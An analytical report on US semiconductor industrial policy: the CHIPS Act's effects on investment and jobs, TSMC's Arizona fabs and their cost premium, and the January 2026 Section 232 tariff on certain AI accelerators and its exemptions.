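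Investment figures suggest that much of the act's early effect was to move planned investment to the US. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) reports that US investment in factory buildings of all kinds rose from $70 billion a year in mid-2021 to almost $150 billion in mid-2024. Clean energy subsidies also contributed to that rise. For much of the period, TSMC and the main memory makers were cutting investment worldwide. They might have cut more without the act, but a US building boom during a worldwide dip is what we would expect if companies were mostly relocating projects they had already planned.

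Building a fab in the United States instead of Taiwan can reduce the world's chip output for a time, because US fabs take longer to build. If a fab that could make 20,000 wafers a month opens a year later as a result, the world loses 240,000 wafers. Some analysts partly blame the slower construction on a shortage of experienced builders. More subsidies don't solve this problem, since the subsidized projects compete for the same workers. The Semiconductor Industry Association expects 58 percent of the new US chip jobs created between 2023 and 2030 to go unfilled.

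With Boston Consulting Group, the association also forecast that the US share of the world's advanced logic capacity would rise from zero to 28 percent by 2032. Supporters of the act often cite such forecasts, but capacity that moves to the US from elsewhere also raises the US share, without adding to the world total.

Critics say that some of the money ended up with shareholders. In *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Pollard and Brown (2026) note that GlobalFoundries won about $1.5 billion and then announced $500 million of share buybacks. The act forbids companies to spend award money on buybacks, but if a company would have paid for a plant itself, an award for that plant frees the same amount of its own cash for other uses. The buybacks show that GlobalFoundries had spare cash, but they don't show that it would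 have built the same plants without help. The company had reached its first two milestones in 2025. Pollard and Brown also put the cost of the act at $280 billion, which includes research and other programs besides the chip plants.

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of the subsidized capacity is additional and how much would have been built elsewhere. The evidence is consistent with the act bringing forward a good deal of capacity or moving it to the United States, while adding little to the world's chip output by late 2026. The act could add more around 2030 if AI demand weakens and companies finish plants that they would have canceled without the subsidies.

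### Jobs near existing chip plants

The most careful statistical study of the act so far measures jobs, because employment data appear sooner than production data. Erten and colleagues compared changes in employment between US counties with chip plants and counties without them. If chip employment rose by 120 jobs in a typical county with plants and by 10 in a typical county without them, they would attribute 110 jobs to the act. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed employment equally in both groups, such as the recovery from the pandemic.

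They made the comparison in two ways. First, they compared 149 counties that already had chip facilities with counties that had other high-tech employers but no chip facilities. Second, they compared 83 counties that had a fab with counties whose chip companies did only other work, such as design. They also repeated each comparison with more weight on the control counties whose earlier trends best matched those of the chip or fab counties.

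| | Counties with any chip facility | Counties with a fab |
|---|---|---|
| Added chip jobs per county | 110 (12.7%) | 180 (11.8%) |
| Added construction jobs per county | 136 | 203 |
| Added chip jobs nationwide | about 16,400 | about 14,900 |

The national figures are the jobs per county multiplied by the number of counties. The increase began around June 2021, when the Senate passed the earlier version of the bill, and was mostly over by the time Biden signed the act. Erten and colleagues therefore attribute it to the expectation of subsidies. They note that shares in chip companies with US plants jumped on May 19, 2021, the day after Senator Chuck Schumer filed the bill, and that some companies openly discussed the subsidies they expected. SkyWater, a foundry in Minnesota, told investors in November 2021 that it was confident the act would pass, and it added 100 jobs at about the same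 time.

The economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and Pinelopi Goldberg criticized this reading in comments published with the paper. Chodorow-Reich pointed out that the comparison counties had fewer than 3,000 chip workers in total, so their chip employment could hardly change. The method therefore gives almost the same answer as a before-and-after count in the counties with chip plants. Confidentiality rules also keep about a quarter of US chip employment out of the county data, including jobs in several places that later won awards.

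Comparing chip employment before and after the act cannot separate its effect from that of the worldwide chip shortage of 2021. Erten and colleagues argue that the shortage was already severe in late 2020, months before hiring picked up, and that chip employment in Canada showed no similar rise. But Canada's industry is only about a tenth the size of the US industry. Chodorow-Reich found that employment in Germany's chip sector, which has about 70,000 workers, rose and fell much as it did in the United States, excluding jumps that occurred when officials reclassified some factories. Factories in Germany could not expect CHIPS Act money, so this suggests that the shortage caused at least part of the US increase.

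Chodorow-Reich also suggested that chipmakers may have needed to expand somewhere in the world because of the shortage, and chosen the United States because of the act. In that case the act created US jobs, but by relocating capacity.

Goldberg noted that the gains had almost entirely disappeared by February 2025, as Intel was laying off workers. The effect may also have been temporary because some companies, she suggested, hired early to strengthen their award applications.

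Even if the estimate of 15,000 or 16,000 jobs were exactly right, little could be inferred from it about AI computing power. A fab that moves from Taiwan to Arizona creates as many US jobs as one that would otherwise not have been built anywhere. Jobs at a plant for car chips count the same as jobs at one for 3-nanometer wafers, and the companies whose early hiring is best documented, SkyWater and GlobalFoundries, make older-generation chips. Fabs also need few workers relative to the value of their equipment, so their output depends mostly on the machines. When economists discussed the paper at the Brookings Institution, John Sabelhaus asked whether the act had reduced chip employment in other countries, but the published summary of the discussion records no answer.

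### How experience in one country lowers costs in another

Subsidies might still raise world output indirectly, because chipmakers get better with practice and some of what they learn reaches other companies. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of this effect using a survey in which chip design companies reported what they had paid foundries in different countries from 2004 to 2019. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers that such companies bought, and no memory chips.

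Foundries don't publish what each wafer costs them, so the team estimated costs from prices. They first estimated how readily buyers switch suppliers when a price rises, which shows how far above its costs a foundry can charge, and subtracted that margin from the price. They also allowed for forward pricing, the practice at issue in the dumping cases of the 1980s. Finally, they accounted for the effects of wages, chip type, date and the foundry's experience on costs, and interpreted any remaining difference between countries as a subsidy.

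By this measure, costs were 6.8 percent lower in Japan than in Taiwan, 6.6 percent lower in South Korea, 6.3 percent lower in China and 4.3 percent lower in the United States. These gaps are not total subsidies, and the method cannot distinguish a subsidy from cheap electricity or better management. It also captures only support that lowers the cost of making each additional wafer. Grants for building fabs do not lower that cost, so a similar study of the CHIPS Act years could miss most of the act's money.

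The estimate of learning is more useful here. In the model, a foundry's cost for a given type of chip is proportional to *H* to the power −0.364, where *H* is its experience:

*H* = 1 + own past output of that type + 0.18 × own past output of other types + 0.14 × other countries' past output of that type

When *H* doubles, cost falls by 1 − 2^(−0.364), or 22.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 16 to 28 percent. This is close to the 20 percent that Irwin and Klenow found for DRAM. But *H* also includes other types of chips and other countries' production, so doubling only a foundry's own output lowers its cost by less than 22 percent.

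For example, suppose a small US foundry has made 100 wafers of a certain type, and a large one in Taiwan has made 700 of the same type. A subsidy leads the US foundry to make another 100. Its experience rises from 199 to 299, and its cost falls by 14 percent. The Taiwanese foundry's experience rises only from 715 to 729, so its cost falls by 0.7 percent. If the Taiwanese foundry had made the 100 extra wafers instead, the US foundry's cost would have fallen by 2.4 percent, even though it made none of them.

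Learning across borders thus helps companies that are behind much more than the leader. Goldberg and colleagues think that customers and equipment makers may carry the knowledge between companies. If TSMC and ASML improve a production step, ASML can apply the improvement with other foundries. Licenses, joint research and engineers who change jobs may also spread knowledge.

In this model, a subsidy takes some orders away from foreign foundries, but they also learn from the subsidized company's output. If the learning lowers costs enough, prices fall, buyers order more chips and the world's output rises. This can happen even if the foreign foundries' profits fall. A subsidy race between governments could then be useful, because a company's early experience lowers its costs the most, and companies in several countries would be gaining that experience at once.

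There is some historical evidence for this. Taiwan's government founded TSMC in 1987 after years of publicly funded research using technology from the US company RCA. South Korea's government also helped its companies enter the chip industry. Those subsidies eventually led to better and cheaper chips worldwide. But Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without a lot of foreign technology, which companies or governments can refuse to share.

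The estimate of cross-border learning also depends on why foundries that started making a type of chip later than the leaders charged less from the beginning. In the model, the lower prices mostly reflect lessons learned from the leaders, but temporary subsidies for new production lines could also explain them. The team cannot rule this out, although they saw the pattern in several countries. If such subsidies were common, the true amount of cross-border learning is smaller than estimated.

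The estimates also don't show how much more the world would produce in a subsidy race. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Goldberg and colleagues were still simulating two countries subsidizing against each other. The answer would depend on whether fabs are full. If they are, a lower cost per wafer raises the foundries' profits but not the number of wafers they make. Experience can still increase the supply of chips if it raises the number of working chips on each wafer.

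### Intel, Samsung and the need for customers

The share of chips on a wafer that work is called the yield. Two fabs with the same machines can have very different outputs if one has many more defects, and large chips suffer most because each is more likely to contain a defect. A textbook approximation is

yield = *e*^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the area of the chip and *D* is the number of defects per square centimeter. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, about 90 percent of phone chips with an area of 1 square centimeter work, but only 45 percent of accelerator dies with an area of 8. With 0.5 defects, the yields are 61 percent and 2 percent. A wafer has room for about 60 such accelerator dies, so the better fab gets 27 good ones from it and the worse fab gets about one. In practice, designers can switch off damaged parts of a die and sell the rest, which makes the difference smaller.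 A new fab might nonetheless be able to make phone chips profitably long before it can make accelerators.

A foundry reduces defects by making many wafers and finding what causes the defects, but it needs customers' orders to make that many. Customers hesitate to order from a foundry with low yields, so a government can pay for the building and machines and still end up with a plant that makes few chips.

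In February 2025, Intel postponed the opening of its plant in New Albany, Ohio, from 2026 to 2030, citing its own needs and market demand. In July it said it might cancel the plant if it could not find more customers. Intel had already won the largest CHIPS Act grant of any company, so a lack of subsidies was not the main obstacle. By contrast, TSMC brought its second Arizona fab forward from 2028 to 2027, according to media reports, because AI customers wanted the chips.

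Intel has since found some customers. In September 2025 it agreed with Nvidia to make products that work with Nvidia's AI systems. It also has a multibillion-dollar deal to make chips for Amazon's cloud business, according to Pollard and Brown. Neither deal means Intel is making Nvidia's accelerators. The Ohio plant, in New Albany, was still under construction in June 2026 and will add nothing to the supply of chips until it opens.

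In August 2025 the government gave up its main way of making Intel build factories. The Trump administration converted Intel's remaining award, together with money from a program for secure military chips, into a 9.9 percent stake in the company. Intel was to get $5.7 billion quickly and no longer had to meet the construction milestones in its original contract. Another $3.2 billion still depended on the terms of the military program. The government can buy a further 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chipmaking business falls below 51 percent. Intel's chief financial officer said the deal was meant to deter a sale of that business.

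The deal weakened Intel's incentive to build. Under the original award, Intel got money only as it completed work, so each step toward a new fab cost it less. Now it has the $5.7 billion whether it builds or not, and can use the money to pay debts, cover losses or finish a fab. Intel also gave up shares for money it had been due to get without giving up any. To the extent that the shares were worth what the government paid, the deal turned a subsidy into an ordinary investment. The deal may still help Intel build in Ohio if the company was short of cash, or if customers are more willing to sign long contracts with a company the government is unlikely to let fail.

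Samsung kept its award but also fell behind schedule. When it announced the Taylor plant in 2021, it expected to start production in 2024. In December 2023 it moved full-scale production to 2025. Trade media linked the delay to slow CHIPS Act payments, and Samsung reportedly pressed officials to pay faster. Its award became final in December 2024, at the end of the year the plant was due to open. The Commerce Department's slow review may well have delayed Samsung, but a company with too few orders would also have a reason to blame the government, so the delay alone does not show that money was the obstacle.

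Intel and Samsung could increase the supply of AI computing power without making accelerators, by taking other orders from TSMC. If a phone maker moved an order for 10,000 wafers a month from TSMC's full fabs to Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, TSMC could use the freed capacity for accelerators, as long as memory makers could supply the extra HBM. But the phone maker would have to redesign its chip for Samsung's process and trust Samsung's yields. The tax credit goes to the fab's owner, so it wouldn't cover the phone maker's redesign or any losses from poor yields.

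## TSMC's Arizona plants: what it costs to make AI chips in the United States

Intel and Samsung have had trouble finding customers for their new US plants, but TSMC has more orders than it can fill. Its site in Phoenix, Arizona, serves many of the same customers as its fabs in Taiwan and is gradually getting the same manufacturing processes. The site is therefore the clearest case for judging whether US production adds to the supply of AI chips, and how much more those chips cost.

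### The site in December 2026

Only one fab in Phoenix is making chips so far. It uses N4, an improved version of TSMC's 5-nanometer process, and its yields match those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. Many observers had expected a US plant to do worse. Goldberg (2024), in *Taiwan, South Korea's model industrial policy*, says the yields match because chipmaking experience belongs largely to the company, which can take it to a new country.

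TSMC broke ground on a fifth Arizona fab on December 4 (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026). By April it had also started early work on the fourth fab and on its first US packaging plant (Phoenix Business Journal, *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*, 2026). Machines are due to start arriving at the third fab in September 2027 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026).

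| Plant | Stage in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First fab (N4) | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab (3-nanometer) | Building finished, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab (2-nanometer and its variant A16) | Under construction | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Early construction | No date |
| Fifth fab | Ground broken | No date |
| First packaging plant | Early construction | No date |

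TSMC has now promised to invest $265 billion. President Trump put the figure at $365 billion at the December ceremony, but TSMC told Reuters that the total had not changed. The U.S. Department of Commerce expects the money to pay for 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to its *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). There is no firm schedule, and chief executive C.C. Wei told analysts on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the timing would depend on the market and on customers' demand.

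TSMC's Arizona plants do not yet make 3-nanometer or 2-nanometer chips. Those two processes brought in 41 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of the October earnings call. TSMC has said Arizona will have about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometer and later processes once the site is complete, but construction will continue beyond 2030. In the meantime, most of the growth is in Taiwan, where TSMC expects to more than double its 2-nanometer capacity in 2027.

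The US fabs also get each process later than Taiwan's do. Taiwan started 3-nanometer production in late 2022, almost five years before Arizona is due to. The delay would matter a lot if customers had switched to newer processes by 2027, but that seems unlikely because TSMC is still adding 3-nanometer fabs in Taiwan and Japan that will open as late as 2028.

### AI chips from Phoenix

In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Phoenix-made wafer for Blackwell, Nvidia's main accelerator at the time. AMD has tested and approved fifth-generation EPYC processors made at the site. These are general-purpose server processors, which AI data centers need alongside accelerators. AMD plans to make the next generation there on the 2-nanometer process. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) also names Broadcom and Qualcomm as customers for the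 expanded site.

The Blackwell dies still need advanced packaging. Neither TSMC's nor Amkor's packaging plant in Arizona is ready, so for now the dies have to go to Asia, mainly to TSMC's lines in Taiwan. Air freight adds little to the cost of such valuable goods, but the dies from Phoenix have to wait in the same packaging queue as everyone else's, which is a bigger problem. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's rival packaging method as a way to relieve the shortage. Until packaging and memory supply catch up, the extra wafers from Arizona can't all be turned into extra accelerators.

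Apple takes much of the Phoenix fab's output and expects to get more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, for iPhones, iPads, watches and other products. A wafer holds about 640 chips of 1 square centimeter, and about 576 of them work if the yield is 90 percent. At that rate, Apple's order would take about 14,500 wafers a month, or fewer if many of the chips are small ones for watches.

Apple's orders in Phoenix can help AI companies by freeing capacity in Taiwan, as a phone maker's switch to Samsung would. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company was converting 5-nanometer machines in Tainan, Taiwan, to make 3-nanometer chips. The Phoenix fab makes no 3-nanometer wafers, which accelerators need most, but it may already be adding to their supply by making it easier for TSMC to give up 5-nanometer capacity in Tainan.

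### Would TSMC have built the same capacity in Taiwan?

Suppose Arizona reaches 30 percent of TSMC's most advanced capacity. The plants will have raised the company's total advanced capacity by 43 percent (100 ÷ 70 = 1.43) if TSMC would have built none of their share elsewhere, and by nothing if it would have built all of it in Taiwan.

TSMC's capacity planning points toward the low end of that range. Executives said on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company forecasts demand from market trends and its customers' product plans to decide how much to build. It chooses overseas sites because customers want some production outside Taiwan and because governments offer support. If TSMC sets its total capacity before choosing locations, a fab in Phoenix replaces one it would have built elsewhere.

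TSMC's spending gives some support to the opposite view:

| Year | Capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $29.8 billion |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion |
| 2026, planned in January | $52–56 billion |
| 2026, planned since July | $60–64 billion |

On the day in July when TSMC raised its 2026 budget, it also added $100 billion to its Arizona plans and said it was building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that in October the company announced another 3-nanometer fab there, due to open in the first half of 2028. Arizona has not stopped TSMC from expanding in Taiwan, but the company might have expanded more there without it. Some of the increase in spending is also inflation, as Wei gave higher machine prices as the second reason for the larger budget, after demand.

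Whether a site in Arizona adds capacity depends mostly on which resource TSMC runs out of first. It does if that resource is land or electricity in Taiwan. Wei said in January that he worried about having enough electricity in Taiwan to expand, and in April that TSMC reserves its land there for the newest process, which has to be near its researchers. But the company did find room in Tainan for the fab it announced in October.

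If engineers or machines are scarcer than land, the Arizona plants mostly move chipmaking capacity rather than add to it. In July 2023 TSMC said that its first Phoenix fab would open late because too few workers had the skills to install chipmaking equipment. It planned to bring in workers from Taiwan, but local construction unions objected until the two sides reached an agreement that December, according to the Congressional Research Service. Installers and machines in Phoenix are not available to a fab in Tainan at the same time. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion, but by October its finance chief called equipment supply tight.

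The second Phoenix fab shows how long construction in the United States can take. When TSMC (2022) announced that it had started building the fab, it expected production to begin in 2026. The fab will now take almost five years from that announcement to volume production, compared with less than two for the new one in Tainan. This comparison somewhat overstates how much slower it is to build in Arizona, because part of the delay came from TSMC's wait for its CHIPS Act award, and the Tainan fab will share facilities with others next door. Still, if the second Phoenix fab had opened on schedule, it would be making 3-nanometer wafers during the current shortage.

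TSMC probably relocated most of the capacity in its first three Phoenix fabs, which it planned before AI demand had outgrown its factories. The later fabs have a better chance of adding to its total capacity, because the company is now building as fast as it can in both Arizona and Taiwan, and Taiwan's electricity supply may come to limit growth there. The later fabs won't make many chips before about 2030.

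### Does TSMC build too cautiously?

Some investors and analysts think how much TSMC builds matters more than where. On the July call, JPMorgan's Gokul Hariharan suggested that a market leader should not want its customers to be short of supply for so long. Deutsche Bank's Robert Sanders said analysts were assuming demand for TSMC's best processes was 30 to 50 percent above supply, and asked whether the true gap was much larger. Wei would not give a number but called the gap very big.

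TSMC could afford to build more. In the first nine months of 2026 it spent only 54 percent of its operating cash flow on new capacity, and it held $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. Its capital spending has risen quickly, but so have its sales, so the share of revenue it invests will be about 35 percent in 2026, compared with 33 percent in 2024. TSMC also keeps underestimating demand. In January it forecast sales growth of almost 30 percent for 2026, and by October it had raised the forecast to 44 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

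Wei has answered that customers' forecasts add up to more chips than they will need. He believes each customer is honest, but "all the truth together is not a truth." For example, if Nvidia and Broadcom both expect to supply the same data center, both will ask TSMC for the wafers, but only one will need them. TSMC therefore checks directly with the cloud companies how far along their buildings, racks and power are, so that its chips don't end up in storage. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, because careless investment on this scale would be a disaster for TSMC. The cloud companies had convinced him that the demand was real, and told him that TSMC's chips were their bottleneck.

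TSMC's caution is reasonable for a company that has to pay for an empty fab itself. Suppose that a fab costs $20 billion and earns $35 billion after running costs if the expected demand appears, but nothing if it doesn't. Building it makes sense for TSMC only if

chance that demand appears > cost of the fab / earnings if demand appears

which here is 20 ÷ 35, or 57 percent. AI companies would want the fab at much lower odds, because they and their customers also profit from its chips. If the chips were worth another $65 billion to them, the fab would be worthwhile for everyone together at 20 percent (20 ÷ 100). TSMC would turn down any project with odds between 20 and 57 percent, although the industry as a whole would gain from it.

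Higher wafer prices would narrow this difference by giving TSMC more of the profit, but Wei says he does not want to raise prices so far that customers can't survive. Customers could also take on some of the risk by paying in advance or promising to buy a fixed number of wafers.

A subsidy can also add capacity, even when the company has plenty of cash, because it reduces the loss if demand disappoints. With the 35 percent US tax credit, the $20 billion fab costs TSMC $13 billion and is worth building if the odds of sufficient demand are at least 37 percent. Higher construction costs cancel out some of this effect. If the same fab cost $25 billion in Arizona, it would cost TSMC $16.25 billion after the credit, and the necessary odds would be 46 percent.

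TSMC's caution about investing probably explains more of the 2026 shortage than the location of its plants does. The company decided on most of this year's capacity when it was still cutting investment after the pandemic, and nearly all of that capacity is in Taiwan. It has much less influence over how much it can add in the next year or two, because new fabs take time to build and equipment is now scarce.

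### Estimates of the extra cost

Estimates of the extra cost of making chips in the United States range from under 10 percent to more than 100 percent. In 2022 TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said on a Brookings Institution podcast that chips from the company's old US plant, near Portland, Oregon, cost about 50 percent more than the same chips from Taiwan. In 2025 Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights estimated that processing a wafer in Arizona cost TSMC less than 10 percent more. That July, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said AMD would pay between 5 and 20 percent more for chips from Arizona.

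The difference appears larger in TSMC's own figures, at least for now. The company regularly estimates how many percentage points its overseas fabs take off its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips). In October 2025 it estimated 1 to 2 points for that year, according to Taiwan News. A year later it expected almost 2 points for 2026, and 3 to 4 points in the following years as more US fabs start up.

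If TSMC charges the same prices everywhere, these figures imply a cost premium of

cost premium = *d* / (*w* × *c*)

where *d* is the loss of margin, *w* is the overseas fabs' share of revenue, and *c* is the cost of making chips in Taiwan as a share of their price. TSMC's gross margin in 2026 is about 66.5 percent, so it would be about 68.5 percent without the overseas fabs, and *c* is 31.5 percent. The result depends heavily on *w*:

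| Overseas fabs' share of revenue | Gross margin overseas | Cost premium |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.5% | 127% |
| 10% | 48.5% | 63% |
| 20% | 58.5% | 32% |

The true share is probably near the low end. If a wafer sells for $20,000, Apple's order from Phoenix would bring in about $3.5 billion a year, or 2 percent of TSMC's revenue. Other customers in Phoenix and the company's fab in Japan add to that, but Arizona has only one working fab. By this measure, chips from the overseas fabs may now cost about twice as much to make as chips from Taiwan.

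Much of that gap comes from the age of the fabs. TSMC spreads the cost of its machines over about five years, so a line with $10 billion of machines has $2 billion of depreciation a year for five years and none after that. The $2 billion comes to about $8,300 a wafer if the line makes 20,000 wafers a month, and twice as much if it makes only 10,000 while it is starting up. The Phoenix fab opened in late 2024, while TSMC's first 5-nanometer lines in Taiwan date from 2020 and have largely finished depreciating.

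A new production line can be expensive even in Taiwan, where TSMC did all of its 2-nanometer production. The 2-nanometer process brought in 8 percent of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and TSMC had expected it to lower the company's margin by 3 to 4 percentage points. Those figures imply a margin on 2-nanometer chips about 44 points below that of other chips, slightly more than the 40-point gap between the overseas fabs and Taiwan in the first row of the table.

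The overseas fabs can therefore take 3 to 4 points off the margin in later years, as forecast, without US production becoming less efficient. If their share of revenue rises from 5 to 20 percent while the loss of margin rises from 2 to 3.5 points, the cost premium falls from 127 to 56 percent. TSMC expects costs to fall as it expands in Arizona, and Chen reports that the first fab is already contributing to profits.

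Construction is more expensive in the United States, but it is only part of the cost of a fab. A fab in Taiwan might have $15 billion worth of machines in a $5 billion building. The machines cost about the same anywhere, so if the building costs twice as much in Arizona, the whole fab costs $25 billion, or 25 percent more. The 35 percent tax credit more than makes up for that, since it offsets a premium of up to 54 percent on the whole fab (1 ÷ 0.65 = 1.54). TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab less than four weeks before the deadline for starting projects that qualify for the credit, and the deadline may have influenced the timing.

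Wages are much higher in Arizona too, but Hutcheson estimated that labor makes up less than 2 percent of the cost of a wafer, since machines do nearly all the work. Scale matters more, because a single fab has to support its own engineers, chemical deliveries and repair services, while a group of fabs can share them. Chang's old plant stayed small, which helps explain his high estimate.

The estimates also measure different things. Hutcheson compared the cost of processing a wafer in each place, excluding the cost of starting up a new site. Su was describing the extra price AMD pays, which may be less than the full extra cost if TSMC accepts a lower margin to keep a customer. TSMC's margin figures cover Japan as well as Arizona, and they include only the extra cost it has not recovered through higher prices or subsidies. A premium of 10 to 30 percent seems plausible for a mature group of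 fabs in Arizona, but nobody will know until the site is larger and its first machines have depreciated.

### From the wafer to the accelerator

Even a large premium on wafers adds little to the price of an accelerator. TSMC doesn't publish wafer prices and Nvidia doesn't publish accelerator prices, so this estimate assumes $20,000 per wafer and $40,000 per accelerator. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a wafer yields about 27 good accelerator dies, at about $740 each. The two logic dies in an accelerator like Blackwell would therefore cost about $1,480, or 3.7 percent of its price.

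Epoch AI estimates that logic dies make up 13 or 14 percent of component costs, which leads to almost the same share. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75 percent in its 2025 fiscal year, so components cost about a quarter of what it charges, and logic dies cost about 3.4 percent (a quarter of 13.5 percent).

How much the price rises also depends on how the seller sets it. Nvidia could add just the extra cost of the wafers, or it could raise the price enough to keep the same percentage margin:

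| Wafer premium | Extra cost per accelerator | Price rise if Nvidia adds only the extra cost | Price rise if Nvidia keeps its percentage margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $148 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 30% | $444 | 1.1% | 4.1% |

While chips are scarce, Nvidia or TSMC may absorb the extra cost, as they might absorb a tariff. TSMC is already absorbing roughly $3.5 billion in 2026, which is almost 2 percentage points of margin on revenue of about $176 billion. AMD is willing to pay up to 20 percent more, so chip designers bear some of the cost as well.

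AI companies would pay more of the premium once supply has caught up with demand, but the effect on AI computing power would still be small. If accelerators cost 4.1 percent more, a buyer with a fixed budget gets 3.9 percent fewer of them. That is a one-time delay of about 16 days in a market that grows 2.5-fold a year. The delay would be shorter if only some of the wafers came from Arizona. The years TSMC needs to build a fab in Phoenix hold AI companies back much more than the price of its wafers does.

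Tariffs could outweigh the extra cost of US wafers. A 25 percent tariff on a $40,000 accelerator is $10,000, more than 20 times what a 30 percent wafer premium would add to its cost. Chip companies would therefore pay more for production in Arizona if it spared them the tariff, for instance through import allowances for companies that build US plants. But an accelerator with dies from Arizona still enters the United States as an import as long as it is packaged in Taiwan.

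## The January 2026 tariff on advanced AI chips and its data-center exemption

Importers currently pay a chip tariff on very few of the accelerators that reach the United States from Taiwan. The tariff that President Trump ordered on January 14, 2026 covers only a few AI chips, and it exempts even those if they are going into a large US data center. It has worked mainly as a 25 percent fee on chips that Nvidia sells to China.

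### Which chips the tariff covers

Trump acted under Section 232, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds after a Commerce Department investigation. The chip investigation ran from April to December 2025. According to the proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), the department found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of those it needs. The commerce secretary recommended an immediate 25 percent tariff on a few AI chips, and broader tariffs after trade negotiations ended.

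The tariff took effect on January 15. It applies only to products in three subheadings of the US tariff schedule: 8471.50 (processing units, including many servers), 8471.80 (other computer units) and 8473.30 (computer parts, including accelerator boards). Loose chips normally enter under a separate heading for integrated circuits, which the tariff does not cover.

The product must also be, or contain, a chip within certain limits for speed and memory. The measure of speed is total processing performance, or TPP:

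TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H200, for example, can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts. The measure of memory is bandwidth, the number of gigabytes per second that can move between the chip and its DRAM, including HBM. The tariff covers a chip in either of these bands:

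- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second;
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

The proclamation doesn't name any chips, but Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority* (2026) identifies the H200 and AMD's MI325X as covered. The makers' published specifications show how closely the bands fit those two:

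| Chip | TPP | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | 20,919 | 5,300 | No |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The tariff does not cover the H100, because its memory is too slow, or the B200, a Blackwell chip, because it is too powerful. Nvidia told investors that Blackwell chips made up the vast majority of its revenue in the quarter to July 26, 2026. Most accelerators for US data centers would therefore enter duty-free even without the exemption, so if Trump ended it but kept the tariff's performance bands, little would change for the companies building those data centers.

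### Who qualifies for an exemption

Importers of covered chips owe no duty if the chips are for one of seven uses:

- US data centers;
- repairs or replacements in the United States;
- research and development in the United States;
- startups in the United States;
- consumer products outside data centers, including gaming, personal computers, workstations and cars;
- civilian industry outside data centers, such as factory robots;
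- the US public sector.

The commerce secretary can exempt other uses that strengthen the US technology supply chain. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) noted that the proclamation gives no details of how this would work.

For the data-center exemption, a "U.S. data center" is a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, inference (running finished models), simulation or synthetic data generation. A site of that size can power roughly 50,000 current accelerators. The threshold applies to each facility rather than to the importer. A company with five 30-megawatt sites would therefore not qualify, but a small company that rents space in a 150-megawatt AI data center should be able to import its chips duty-free.

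The definition sets no date after which load counts as new, so the owner of a large site that opened in 2023 cannot be sure that replacing old chips with H200s qualifies. It is also unclear whether the power has to be connected when the chips arrive.

Many smaller companies, including many that most people would not call startups, can use the startup exemption instead. The proclamation uses the securities-law definition of an "emerging growth company", which is a company that has annual revenue below about $1.2 billion and has not been publicly traded for more than about five years.

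### What an importer has to show

Every importer of goods in the three subheadings must declare a code that determines whether the tariff applies. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* lists the codes. Code 9903.79.01 means the importer owes 25 percent, 9903.79.02 means the chip is outside the performance bands, and 9903.79.03 means the chip is for a US data center. The other six exempt uses have their own codes.

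An importer can prove that a chip is outside the bands with a specification sheet. The seven exempt uses are harder to prove because, as the customs broker Joffroy explains, they depend on what the importer intends to do with the chip. The customs agency's January guidance did not ask for any particular evidence. But according to the law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the agency requires documents showing the actual use when it grants similar exemptions, such as those for farm machinery. Careful importers will therefore keep such documents. The Commerce Department can still introduce formal certificates.

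The exemptions could be easy to abuse because the rules set no minimum time that chips must stay in the exempt use. An importer might declare H200s for a large data center in Texas and later move them to a smaller site or sell them abroad. Sending the chips to China would still require an export license.

### How a chip for China comes to pay the tariff

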